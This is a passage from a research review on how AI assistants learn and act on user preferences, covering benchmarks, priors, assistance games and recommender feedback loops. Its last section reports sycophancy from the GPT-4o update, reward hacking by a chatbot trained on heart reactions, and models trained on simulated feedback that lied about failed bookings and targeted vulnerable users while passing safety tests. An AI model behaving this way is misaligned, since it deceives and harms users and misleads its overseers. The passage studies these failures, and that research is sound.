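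Shin and colleagues also gave agents the history of a person with opposing preferences. The best agent's success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as with no history, so the earlier improvement must have come from information about the right person and not from general hints about using the websites.

Each preference in AdaptArena appears in only one past session. In PersonaTrail, the test of browsing histories, users showed the same preference repeatedly, and agents completed a much larger share of the requests than in AdaptArena. The tests differ in other ways, but repetition probably makes a preference easier to recognise.

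BehaviorBench has the advantage that its traders risked real money. But a model could predict trades well without learning anyone's preferences, for example by relying on accounts' tendency to buy several times before selling. Yang and colleagues also point out that one account may belong to several people or to a program.

For AndroidIntent, Lyu and colleagues treated the first 80% of each person's records as history and searched the rest for actions that this history could explain. Annotators confirmed 775 preferences, which the researchers then removed from the instructions, for example by leaving out the name of the app that the person always used. The model Qwen3-VL scored 52.9 with complete instructions and 26.6 with the vague ones. A memory system that grouped similar past actions raised the score to 42.3, recovering about 60% of the loss. The test contains only cases where a pattern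 existed, so it doesn't show how often someone's history can clarify a vague instruction.

### Knowing when help is wanted

An assistant that offers help unasked also has to know when a person would welcome it. In JARVIS-Bench, ten models judged whether 15 participants wanted help at 254 moments taken from their logs. The participants had marked 111 of these moments as times they wanted help. The models could read the full logs of each participant's earlier days.

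Given text descriptions of the moments, the best of the ten models had an F1 score of 0.71. A program that always predicted yes would score 0.61, and four of the models did no better. The models also had to explain what help the participant needed. Their explanations matched the participant's own in at most 40% of the cases where the participant wanted help. The test did not include the newest models, which might do better.

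The test makes the task look easier than it would be in practice, because participants wanted help in 44% of the test moments but in only about 5% of all the real events they logged. In daily life, an assistant with the same error rate would interrupt people unnecessarily far more often.

AndroidIntent had a similar result. Using Lyu and colleagues' memory system, GPT-5.1 made a suggestion at 81% of the moments that fitted a person's routine. It also made one at 49% of the moments when the person needed nothing, and this false alarm rate was 62% when the model had only the most recent records.

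### Starting with no history

The period when a system has recorded little or no behaviour from a new user is called the cold start. Systems usually begin with what other people chose in the same situation, but a new product has no such records.

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model's first guess instead. One of its examples is a choice between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground railway in Switzerland.

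1. **Describe the choice.** The language model receives a description of the options and, if available, of the traveller. In the example, she is a woman aged 39 to 54 who is commuting and pays her own fare.
2. **Estimate the trade-offs.** The model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for one form of transport over another if time and cost were equal. Reward weights have no natural unit, so money gives the model something familiar to reason about.
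3. **Convert them into weights.** If each franc of cost has a weight of −*c* and she would pay *V* francs to save an hour, each minute of travel has a weight of −*cV*/60. If *V* is 30, a journey that is 40 minutes shorter is worth an extra 20 francs to her.
4. **Form a prior.** These weights become the centre of a normal distribution. The researchers set its width themselves, because the ranges that the language model gave were far too narrow.
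5. **Learn from choices.** Each time she chooses, the program updates the distribution with Bayes's rule. It uses the Boltzmann choice model, with a reward that is the weighted sum of time, cost and the other features.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets, with 100 people from each. Before any choices were observed, predictions based on the language model's guess were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior, which treats every weight as zero on average. The smallest gain was for choices between petrol and electric cars (from 48.5% to 53.5%), and the largest was for trips in London (from 21.6% to 61.9%). The London gain slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse there than the 25% expected from random guessing.

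The advantage did not last long, and on three datasets a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. A prior based on a full survey of other people's choices was also more accurate than the language model's guess on all seven datasets. On six of them, the guess was as accurate as a prior based on a survey of at most about six people. On the seventh, a study of beer buyers, it matched a survey of about 65. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the guess matched a survey of between six and 40 people.

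The language model's predictions mostly reflected people in general. On four of the seven datasets, they were more accurate when the model had no information about the individual. The method is therefore more useful for launching a product than for adding a new user to an established one.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, build the first guess into the assistant's training. They took 1,000 invented people from a collection based on US census statistics, and a language model wrote a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, a simulated assistant offered help, and the simulated person reacted and explained what they would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 examples covering timing, priorities, independence, communication style and differences between settings.

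The researchers trained a small language model on these examples so that it would behave reasonably from the start. It then adapts to its user on the user's device by adjusting its internal activations instead of its parameters. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses, and their satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. Those results reflect both the pretraining and the adaptation, so they don't show how well the assistant worked on the first day.

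Agentic-Priors produces a separate guess about a person's preferences that an engineer can read, and specifies how quickly new choices should change it. But the options must have comparable features, such as price and travel time. Training on simulated people can cover vaguer matters, such as whether to interrupt someone who is cooking, though the resulting behaviour is hidden in the model's parameters.

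Both methods rely on what a language model has learned about people, which may be wrong. Five raters checked a sample of Xuan and colleagues' simulated preferences and marked 67% of the examples as usable and another 25% as borderline. These ratings show that the examples were mostly plausible, but they don't show whether real people with the same backgrounds would want the same things.

### What kind of data helps

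In the experiments, a longer history helped, but often with diminishing returns. In JARVIS-Bench, history beyond the first two weeks added only 1.8 points on average. BehaviorBench had a similar pattern for traders' final positions, where accuracy rose sharply with a modest history, but predictions of the next trade kept improving up to the full history.

A long history can also become hard to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 56 users for *VitaBench 2.0*, with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appeared, changed or disappeared over time. Agents had to infer these preferences from constructed conversations and activity records that included irrelevant material, then place orders or book travel. Another language model judged the results against a list of requirements. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 50.3% of the time with the whole history in its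 prompt and 45.4% of the time with its own notes instead.

Agents generally did worse on a user's later tasks, when more history had built up. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling long records, although changes in the user's preferences may also have contributed. Some failures had causes other than not learning the preferences, since Claude models averaged only 51.2% even when the researchers gave them the correct ones.

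Theory adds another limit. Because of the identifiability problem, some preferences remain indistinguishable however long a system watches the same kind of choice.

Records are most useful when they cover the area of life in question. When Zhang and colleagues removed all entertainment from the JARVIS-Bench logs, accuracy on questions about leisure fell by 10 to 16 points, depending on the model family. Removing waking times, bedtimes and naps lowered accuracy on questions about daily routine by less than two points, perhaps because other events already showed when people were up. The logs included invented events, so the exact figures may not hold for logs of real events.

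None of these tests measured the benefit of watching the same person choose under different conditions, which theory also favours.

The experimental evidence on the value of recent records is mixed. In AndroidIntent, giving the agent a person's latest records raised its score from 26.6 to 33.2, while giving it the records most relevant to the request raised it to 35.4. In BehaviorBench, GPT-5.4 predicted the next trade better from recent trades (75.4%) than from a written profile (69.1%), but it predicted final positions better from the profile (73.2%) than from recent trades (70.8%).

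These comparisons changed the form or relevance of the records as well as their age, so they don't isolate the effect of recency. The case for recent data is mainly theoretical. If someone's preferences have changed, old records describe what they used to want. But an assistant booking a summer holiday may find nothing useful in the past month, and last year's trip may be its best evidence.

The argument for recording the options people turned down is mostly theoretical, since the Boltzmann choice model requires the full set of options. Getting that set can be difficult in practice. The original London travel diaries recorded only the trips people made, so other researchers had to reconstruct the routes, times and costs of the forms of transport the travellers had not used.

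None of these experiments measured how much accuracy a system loses without such records. The closest support comes from the search study by Joachims and colleagues, in which comparisons of clicked and skipped results mostly matched human judges' assessments.

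## How learned preferences guide later decisions

An assistant rarely knows a person's preference for certain, but it still has to act. The standard approach in decision theory is to work out how good each option would be under every hypothesis about the person, weight those rewards by the posterior, and take the option with the highest average:

expected reward of *a* = Σ P(θ | evidence) × *R*(*a*; θ)

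In the heating example, after one choice of 21 degrees, the controller's posterior probability is 0.88 that the ideal is 21 degrees and 0.12 that it is 19. The reward is minus the distance from the ideal, so the option with the highest expected reward has the smallest expected distance.

| Setting | Error if the ideal is 19 | Error if the ideal is 21 | Expected error at 0.88 | Expected error at even odds |
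|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees | 0 | 2 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 20 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 degrees | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

At 0.88, the controller should set 21. At even odds, all three settings are equally good on average.

### What a question is worth

A truthful answer from the resident would reduce the expected error to zero, so at a posterior of 0.88, a question is worth asking only if it bothers the resident less than a room 0.24 degrees off would. At even odds, that limit rises to 1 degree.

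Those figures are for a single evening. If the preference is stable, the answer also helps on later evenings, so a question that is too annoying to ask for one night may be worth asking at the start of winter. But people sometimes answer carelessly. If the resident's answer is right only 90% of the time, the value of asking at 0.88 falls from 0.24 degrees to about 0.04, because an answer of "19" would give the controller little basis for choosing between temperatures.

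The controller could also wait and watch the resident without interrupting. At even odds, seeing the resident choose once among the three settings would cut the expected error from 1 degree to about 0.42. At a probability of 0.88, one more observation would not help, because information is useful only if it could change what the controller does. Even if the resident chose 19, the posterior would only return to even odds, where 21 is still as good as any other setting.

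### Acting, asking and waiting

Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Lumière, applied this reasoning to interruptions in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting or see their calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

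The best choice depends on how good each option would be if the person wanted help and if they didn't. Suppose the values are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the assistant does | Help is wanted | Help is not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0.4 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that help is wanted, acting has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.6*p*, asking 0.8, and doing nothing 1 − 0.5*p*. The assistant should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.4, ask when *p* is between 0.4 and about 0.67, and act when *p* is higher. Cursor's 25% threshold for code suggestions comes from the same kind of calculation, without the option of asking.

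The thresholds depend on the situation. If an unwanted appointment window would cover a document the person is concentrating on, the 0.4 in the table might fall to 0, and the threshold for acting would rise to 0.8. LookOut let users change these values or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also found that people took longer to accept help when a message was longer, presumably because they were still reading. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with long messages. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, since the person can easily finish the job and has nothing to undo.

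### Costly and irreversible actions

In Horvitz's calculation, the more harmful a mistake would be, the more confident an assistant must be before it acts. This is a good start, but it depends on the assistant's probability estimate being accurate, and it covers only the current decision.

Suppose a household robot estimates a 90% chance that its owner doesn't want a pile of old magazines. Throwing them away is worth 1 if the robot is right and −8 if it is wrong, so the expected value is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, slightly better than the 0 for leaving them. But if the true probability is 88%, the expected value is −0.08, and leaving them is better. Few systems can predict their users' preferences accurately enough to rely on a difference of two percentage points, and the confidence ratings in general user models were much less accurate than that.

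The robot could instead put the magazines in a box. If this is worth 0.7 when the owner doesn't want them and −1 when the owner does, the average is 0.53. The owner can take a magazine back out, which corrects the mistake and lets the robot learn something about their preferences. Neither is possible if the robot throws the pile away. A robot that compares only immediate averages will overlook the value of what it could learn, so it has to plan further ahead.

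### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine act in the same environment for the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Both try to maximise

*J* = expected value of Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

- *s* is the situation at step *t*, and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the machine at that step.
- θ is the person's goal, which the machine can't observe.
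- γ is the discount factor.

The sum covers the whole game, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be worthwhile if it reveals enough about θ to improve later actions. Asking a question or watching for a while then becomes part of the plan, without a separate rule for when to do it. The person also has a reason to act in ways that reveal θ.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that assistance games remove a reason for machines to deceive people. A model trained on approval can earn reward by making bad work look good, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the person's actual goal. But to train a machine this way, researchers need to know that goal, which is easy in a simulation and much harder with real users.

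### Building a house for someone who won't describe it

Earlier research had mostly used tiny worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the video game Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player built a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks while an assistant tried to help. Only the player could see a plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earned 1 point, and each wrong one lost 1.

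They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, their own method, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the player's next action and the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house. A search program then simulates possible sequences of actions and averages their rewards over the predicted goals, as the heating controller does with its two possible goals. If a position has a 70% chance of being stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.

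The assistant trained with a simulated player because it needed far more practice than any volunteer would tolerate. Simulated players that always built efficiently were poor models of people. The best assistants trained with simulated players that combined some planning with imitation of five real players, recorded in 18 sessions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in two other ways. One predicted the player's next action and took it when confident, like autocomplete. The other was further trained to imitate an expert human helper. The table shows results with the simulated player.

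| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often removed the others.

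The imitation-trained assistant was a fairly weak baseline because its examples of expert help came from only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method they hope to replace, because it was difficult to apply to this game. The assistant also could not ask questions, so the experiment supports the part of the theory about watching and being corrected but doesn't test whether such an assistant would ask good questions.

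### When an action is also a message

An assistant can interpret an action as ordinary work or as a hint. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can matter with an example in which a person and a robot build a small shape out of blocks. Two blocks already form a tower, and each partner will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and the other on top.

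Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of *b*, and the person puts a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people choose actions as if they were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape would always put the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape would do so half the time, since they need both blocks eventually. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the wide shape becomes

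*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting the first block on top would not help the person either, because it would convince the robot that they wanted the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is thinking about how it will react. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to put the first block on top, which would make that goal clear. So when the person puts a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the wide shape and completes it. Signalling this way takes the person no extra effort, because placing the block is also a useful step towards the goal.

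Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works perfectly when people are fully rational and every goal has its own cost-free signal. They calculated the results without testing any people. With less rational people, the robot becomes less certain, and if *b* is very small it may still build the wrong shape. The pragmatic robot can also be wrong when the literal one would be right. For example, if someone who wants the tall shape puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, the pragmatic robot may take this as a request for the wide shape.

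### Asking first and learning from corrections

Language-based assistants can ask users directly about their preferences. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a three-step system developed at Meta.

1. **Before acting**, the agent searches its written notes about the user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and stores the answer.
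2. **It acts**, using the request, the relevant notes and any answer it has just received.
3. **After a mistake**, the user corrects it. A language model decides whether the correction contains a preference, then rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

In their example, Kate says she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings her another Coke. She explains that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the agent adds this to its notes. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but by then she has switched to coffee. The agent has no reason to ask what she wants, because her preference already seems to be in its notes, so it can learn of the change only if she corrects it.

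The researchers tested PAHF with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated shoppers. The agent learned each user's preferences from scratch, then handled new requests without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of requests the agent handled correctly.

| Method | Robot, new users | Robot, after the change | Shopping, new users | Shopping, after the change |
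|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the scores by at most 3.4 points, although it also prevented many mistakes while the agent was first learning a user's preferences. After the robot users' preferences changed, an agent that only asked questions did worse than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking.

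New shoppers were difficult because most of the products nearly suited them but had one unacceptable feature. The higher score after the change may reflect the second round of learning. The agent without memory did no better after the change, so the requests had probably not become easier.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an agent that updates its notes after the first error needs to make only one mistake for each change in preference, provided the requests are otherwise unambiguous and the correction reveals the right action. The simulated shoppers nearly met the last condition, since they always named the feature that ruled a product out. Real users often complain without saying what is wrong, or put up with the wrong product.

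### Turning a short conversation into rules

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which asks most of its questions at the start. A language model reads about ten sample tasks and looks for preferences that would affect them, such as whether someone likes hot or cold drinks. It asks about these, then writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." The agent applies the rules to later tasks without rereading the conversation.

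After that, CLIPR may ask again only if its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average. It accepts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions that the user has already judged. In a test with a simulated user who gave misleading answers, it accepted 8 of 33 proposed revisions.

CLIPR had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets in the main tests, though the margins varied a lot.

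| Dataset | CLIPR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| AmbiK (kitchen requests) | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Housekeep (tidying) | 47.8% | 44.4% |
| Mobile Manipulation (fetching objects) | 67.1% | 60.3% |

It also used up to 96% fewer calls to a language model than CIPHER, the method that learns from edited drafts. In most cases, rules written by one language model also worked with others.

Hyk and Saisubramanian then tested CLIPR with 30 people on kitchen tasks and on new kinds of task that involved the same preferences. It was right 84.0% of the time on familiar tasks, compared with 69.5% for GATE, a method that asks similar questions but keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules. On new kinds of task, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, not a significant difference. The new tasks were evidently no harder than the familiar ones, so they are a fairly easy test of how well the rules transfer.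 Participants found that CLIPR took less effort than the other methods, and nearly all agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

CLIPR needs few conversations, but it assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision and names the right option after each mistake. In the main tests, the researchers' labels supplied this feedback, which would be a considerable burden for a real user to give.

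CLIPR also assumes that preferences stay the same. Suppose a user has approved 40 servings of Coke and then asks for Sprite ten times. If CLIPR hasn't revised its rules in that time, a rule for Sprite would fit only ten of the 50 decisions, so CLIPR would reject it. PAHF would rewrite its note after the first correction, but a careless remark could overwrite a good note just as quickly. PAHF is therefore better when preferences change often, while CLIPR is better when they are stable and feedback is unreliable.

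### Using a true preference in the wrong place

An assistant can know a user's preferences accurately and still misuse them. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user who refuses to see tribute bands and later wants a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. The assistant recommends the "original" branch and mentions the user's rule about concerts, which is irrelevant to the choice of restaurant. In another case, a woman with severe social anxiety needs private appointments and would prefer a female practitioner "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, an assistant that makes the practitioner's sex its main criterion is treating a mild preference as a requirement.

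*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions based on long conversations to test whether assistants overuse what they remember about a user. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's interests. Others tested whether an assistant would agree with the user's mistaken beliefs or keep returning to the same preference. Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%, depending on the memory system and the language model.

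Part of that fall was inevitable, because an assistant with no memory can't bring up a user's hobbies at the wrong moment. The differences between memory systems are more informative. On completely unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 with a simple search of past conversations and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate system that organises memories about the user. But MemU was better at answering questions that required memory, so switching to the simpler system would make those answers worse.

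Most of these systems judge relevance as CIPHER does, by comparing embeddings. Hu and colleagues found that the systems usually retrieved something even when nothing was relevant, and that the language model then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as it gave the question, after adjusting for length. A similarity threshold could remove unrelated memories, but not those that were very similar to the question yet had no bearing on the answer. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the memories, which helped somewhat but often made the assistant worse at using the preferences it did need.

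Storing the circumstances along with a preference should help an assistant judge when to apply it. "Kate likes Coke" will match any request for a drink, while "Kate prefers tea when she is sleepy" at least specifies when it applies. PAHF also uses a language model to extract the details relevant to the current task from the notes it retrieves. But a person may never have mentioned a relevant exception, and some exceptions depend on manners more than facts. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) therefore tests whether an assistant can leave out personal information that would be awkward to mention or that the user has asked it not to use.

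Even a relevant preference may be out of date. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 conversations and asked which reply they preferred. When a user's preference was well established, people chose a reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When later remarks had cast doubt on the preference, they chose such a reply only 8.5% of the time, and mostly preferred replies that asked a question, checked the preference or offered alternatives. When the user had clearly changed their mind, they chose a reply that acted on the old preference 6% of the time.

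Eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, adjusted much less. On average, they mainly acted on the old preference in 83% of replies when it was established, 59% when it was in doubt and 52% when the user had changed their mind. Their main difficulty was choosing the strategy unprompted, since they could usually pick out a suitable reply from four options and followed the right strategy 95% of the time when told which one to use.

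Dey and colleagues gave the models explicit instructions and worked examples, but this often made them more cautious about everything, including preferences that were still valid. Training worked better. In four smaller models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of replies with a suitable strategy from 48% to 55.5%. The researchers then used the models' internal activations, which show what strategy a model is about to use, to add a reward that was higher when the strategy matched what people preferred in that situation. This raised the share to 65.5%.

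## How learning from users can distort what is learned

When a system acts on a preference, it changes the evidence it will learn from next, as the heating controller does when it warms the flat before the resident comes home. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the same loop in services that suggest videos or articles. What the service shows affects what people do, and the service is retrained on that behaviour before it chooses what to show next. Errors can therefore grow with each round instead of averaging out.

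### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

Suppose a news app shows a reader 100 stories a day, starting with 50 on sport and 50 on science. The reader likes both, and opens 52% of the sport stories and 48% of the science stories they see. On the first day, that is 26 sport stories and 24 science stories, so sport gets 52% of the clicks.

The app then matches the next day's mix to the clicks, showing 52 sport stories and 48 science stories. The reader's tastes haven't changed, but they now open about 27 sport stories and 23 science stories, so on the third day the app shows 54 sport stories. Each round multiplies the ratio of sport to science by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083.

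| Day | Sport stories shown | Science stories shown | Sport's share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 52% |
| 11 | 69 | 31 | 71% |
| 21 | 83 | 17 | 84% |
| 31 | 92 | 8 | 92% |

After a month, the reader seems to have almost no interest in science, though they would still open nearly half of any science stories they saw.

The app's mistake is to count clicks without counting how many items it showed on each topic. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simple model of a video platform that instead uses the percentage of recommended items a user has clicked. By that measure, the reader's scores would stay at 52% for sport and 48% for science every day. But as the app showed less science, its estimate for science would become less reliable, and if it stopped showing science altogether, it would get no new evidence about the reader's interest in it.

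The initial lean may also be due to chance. If the reader liked both subjects equally but happened to open 27 sport stories and 23 science stories on the first day, the app would show 54 and 46 the next day, and its rule would not tend to bring the mix back to even.

In this example the reader's tastes stay the same, but a month of reading about sport might make a real reader care more about it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The app's record might be accurate by the end of the month, but only because the app had helped to create the preference.

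### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training chat assistants on users' reactions can create the same loop. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too geared towards pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

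OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update that made a model sycophantic added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

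The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. The ratings are explicit feedback, so asking people to judge an answer does not avoid the problem.

OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update. But the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to what the new reward already encouraged, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in that reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

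Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had warned that something was wrong with the new version.

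By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

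The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored March version was also too sycophantic, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the same of the last couple of updates.

### Training on heart reactions

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of user ratings. Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

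The three tested versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to end conversations because people often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant one, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version that put the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is reward hacking, as when Cursor's coding agent learned to avoid risky edits.

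The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%. There is also little evidence that more hearts meant happier users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, but that is only a correlation.

### Models that singled out vulnerable users

An earlier experiment produced much worse behaviour by training on feedback from simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small, safety-trained Llama model that behaved well in almost all their tests. They then repeated three steps.

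1. The current model talked to simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rated its answers.
3. The researchers trained the model to produce more answers like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to give it. When a flight booking failed and the user could not see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also played down the risks of harmful actions that users were considering and agreed with extreme political views.

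The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give such answers. In a second, more informative version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

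Such targeting is hard to detect. In the 2% experiment, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

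The second was to have another language model veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking experiment, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later simulated similar settings, in which some users wanted validation and others were open to advice. It found that safety training could either reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the setting. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that better performance came with more harmful behaviour. Neither study used real users, so neither can show how often real feedback would have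 these effects.

### What real users reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for cases where it might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution.

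In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained on these ratings could therefore learn to produce more such conversations. But the study was observational, and users may have liked something else about them, such as a clear answer to a difficult question.

Experiments suggest that flattery can also distort what models learn from users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy made people trust a model more.

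Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), however, found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They argue that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying, and they used a language model to make that distinction in three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%.

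Some results differed greatly from these averages. When users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, the gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena is the closer of the two to a product that collects ratings from whoever uses it. A small average preference can also matter, since the news reader's click rates differed by only four points.

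Some sycophancy doesn't require training on feedback. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The users were invented, but any assistant that consults a stored profile before it answers may have the same problem.

### Preferences before, during and after influence

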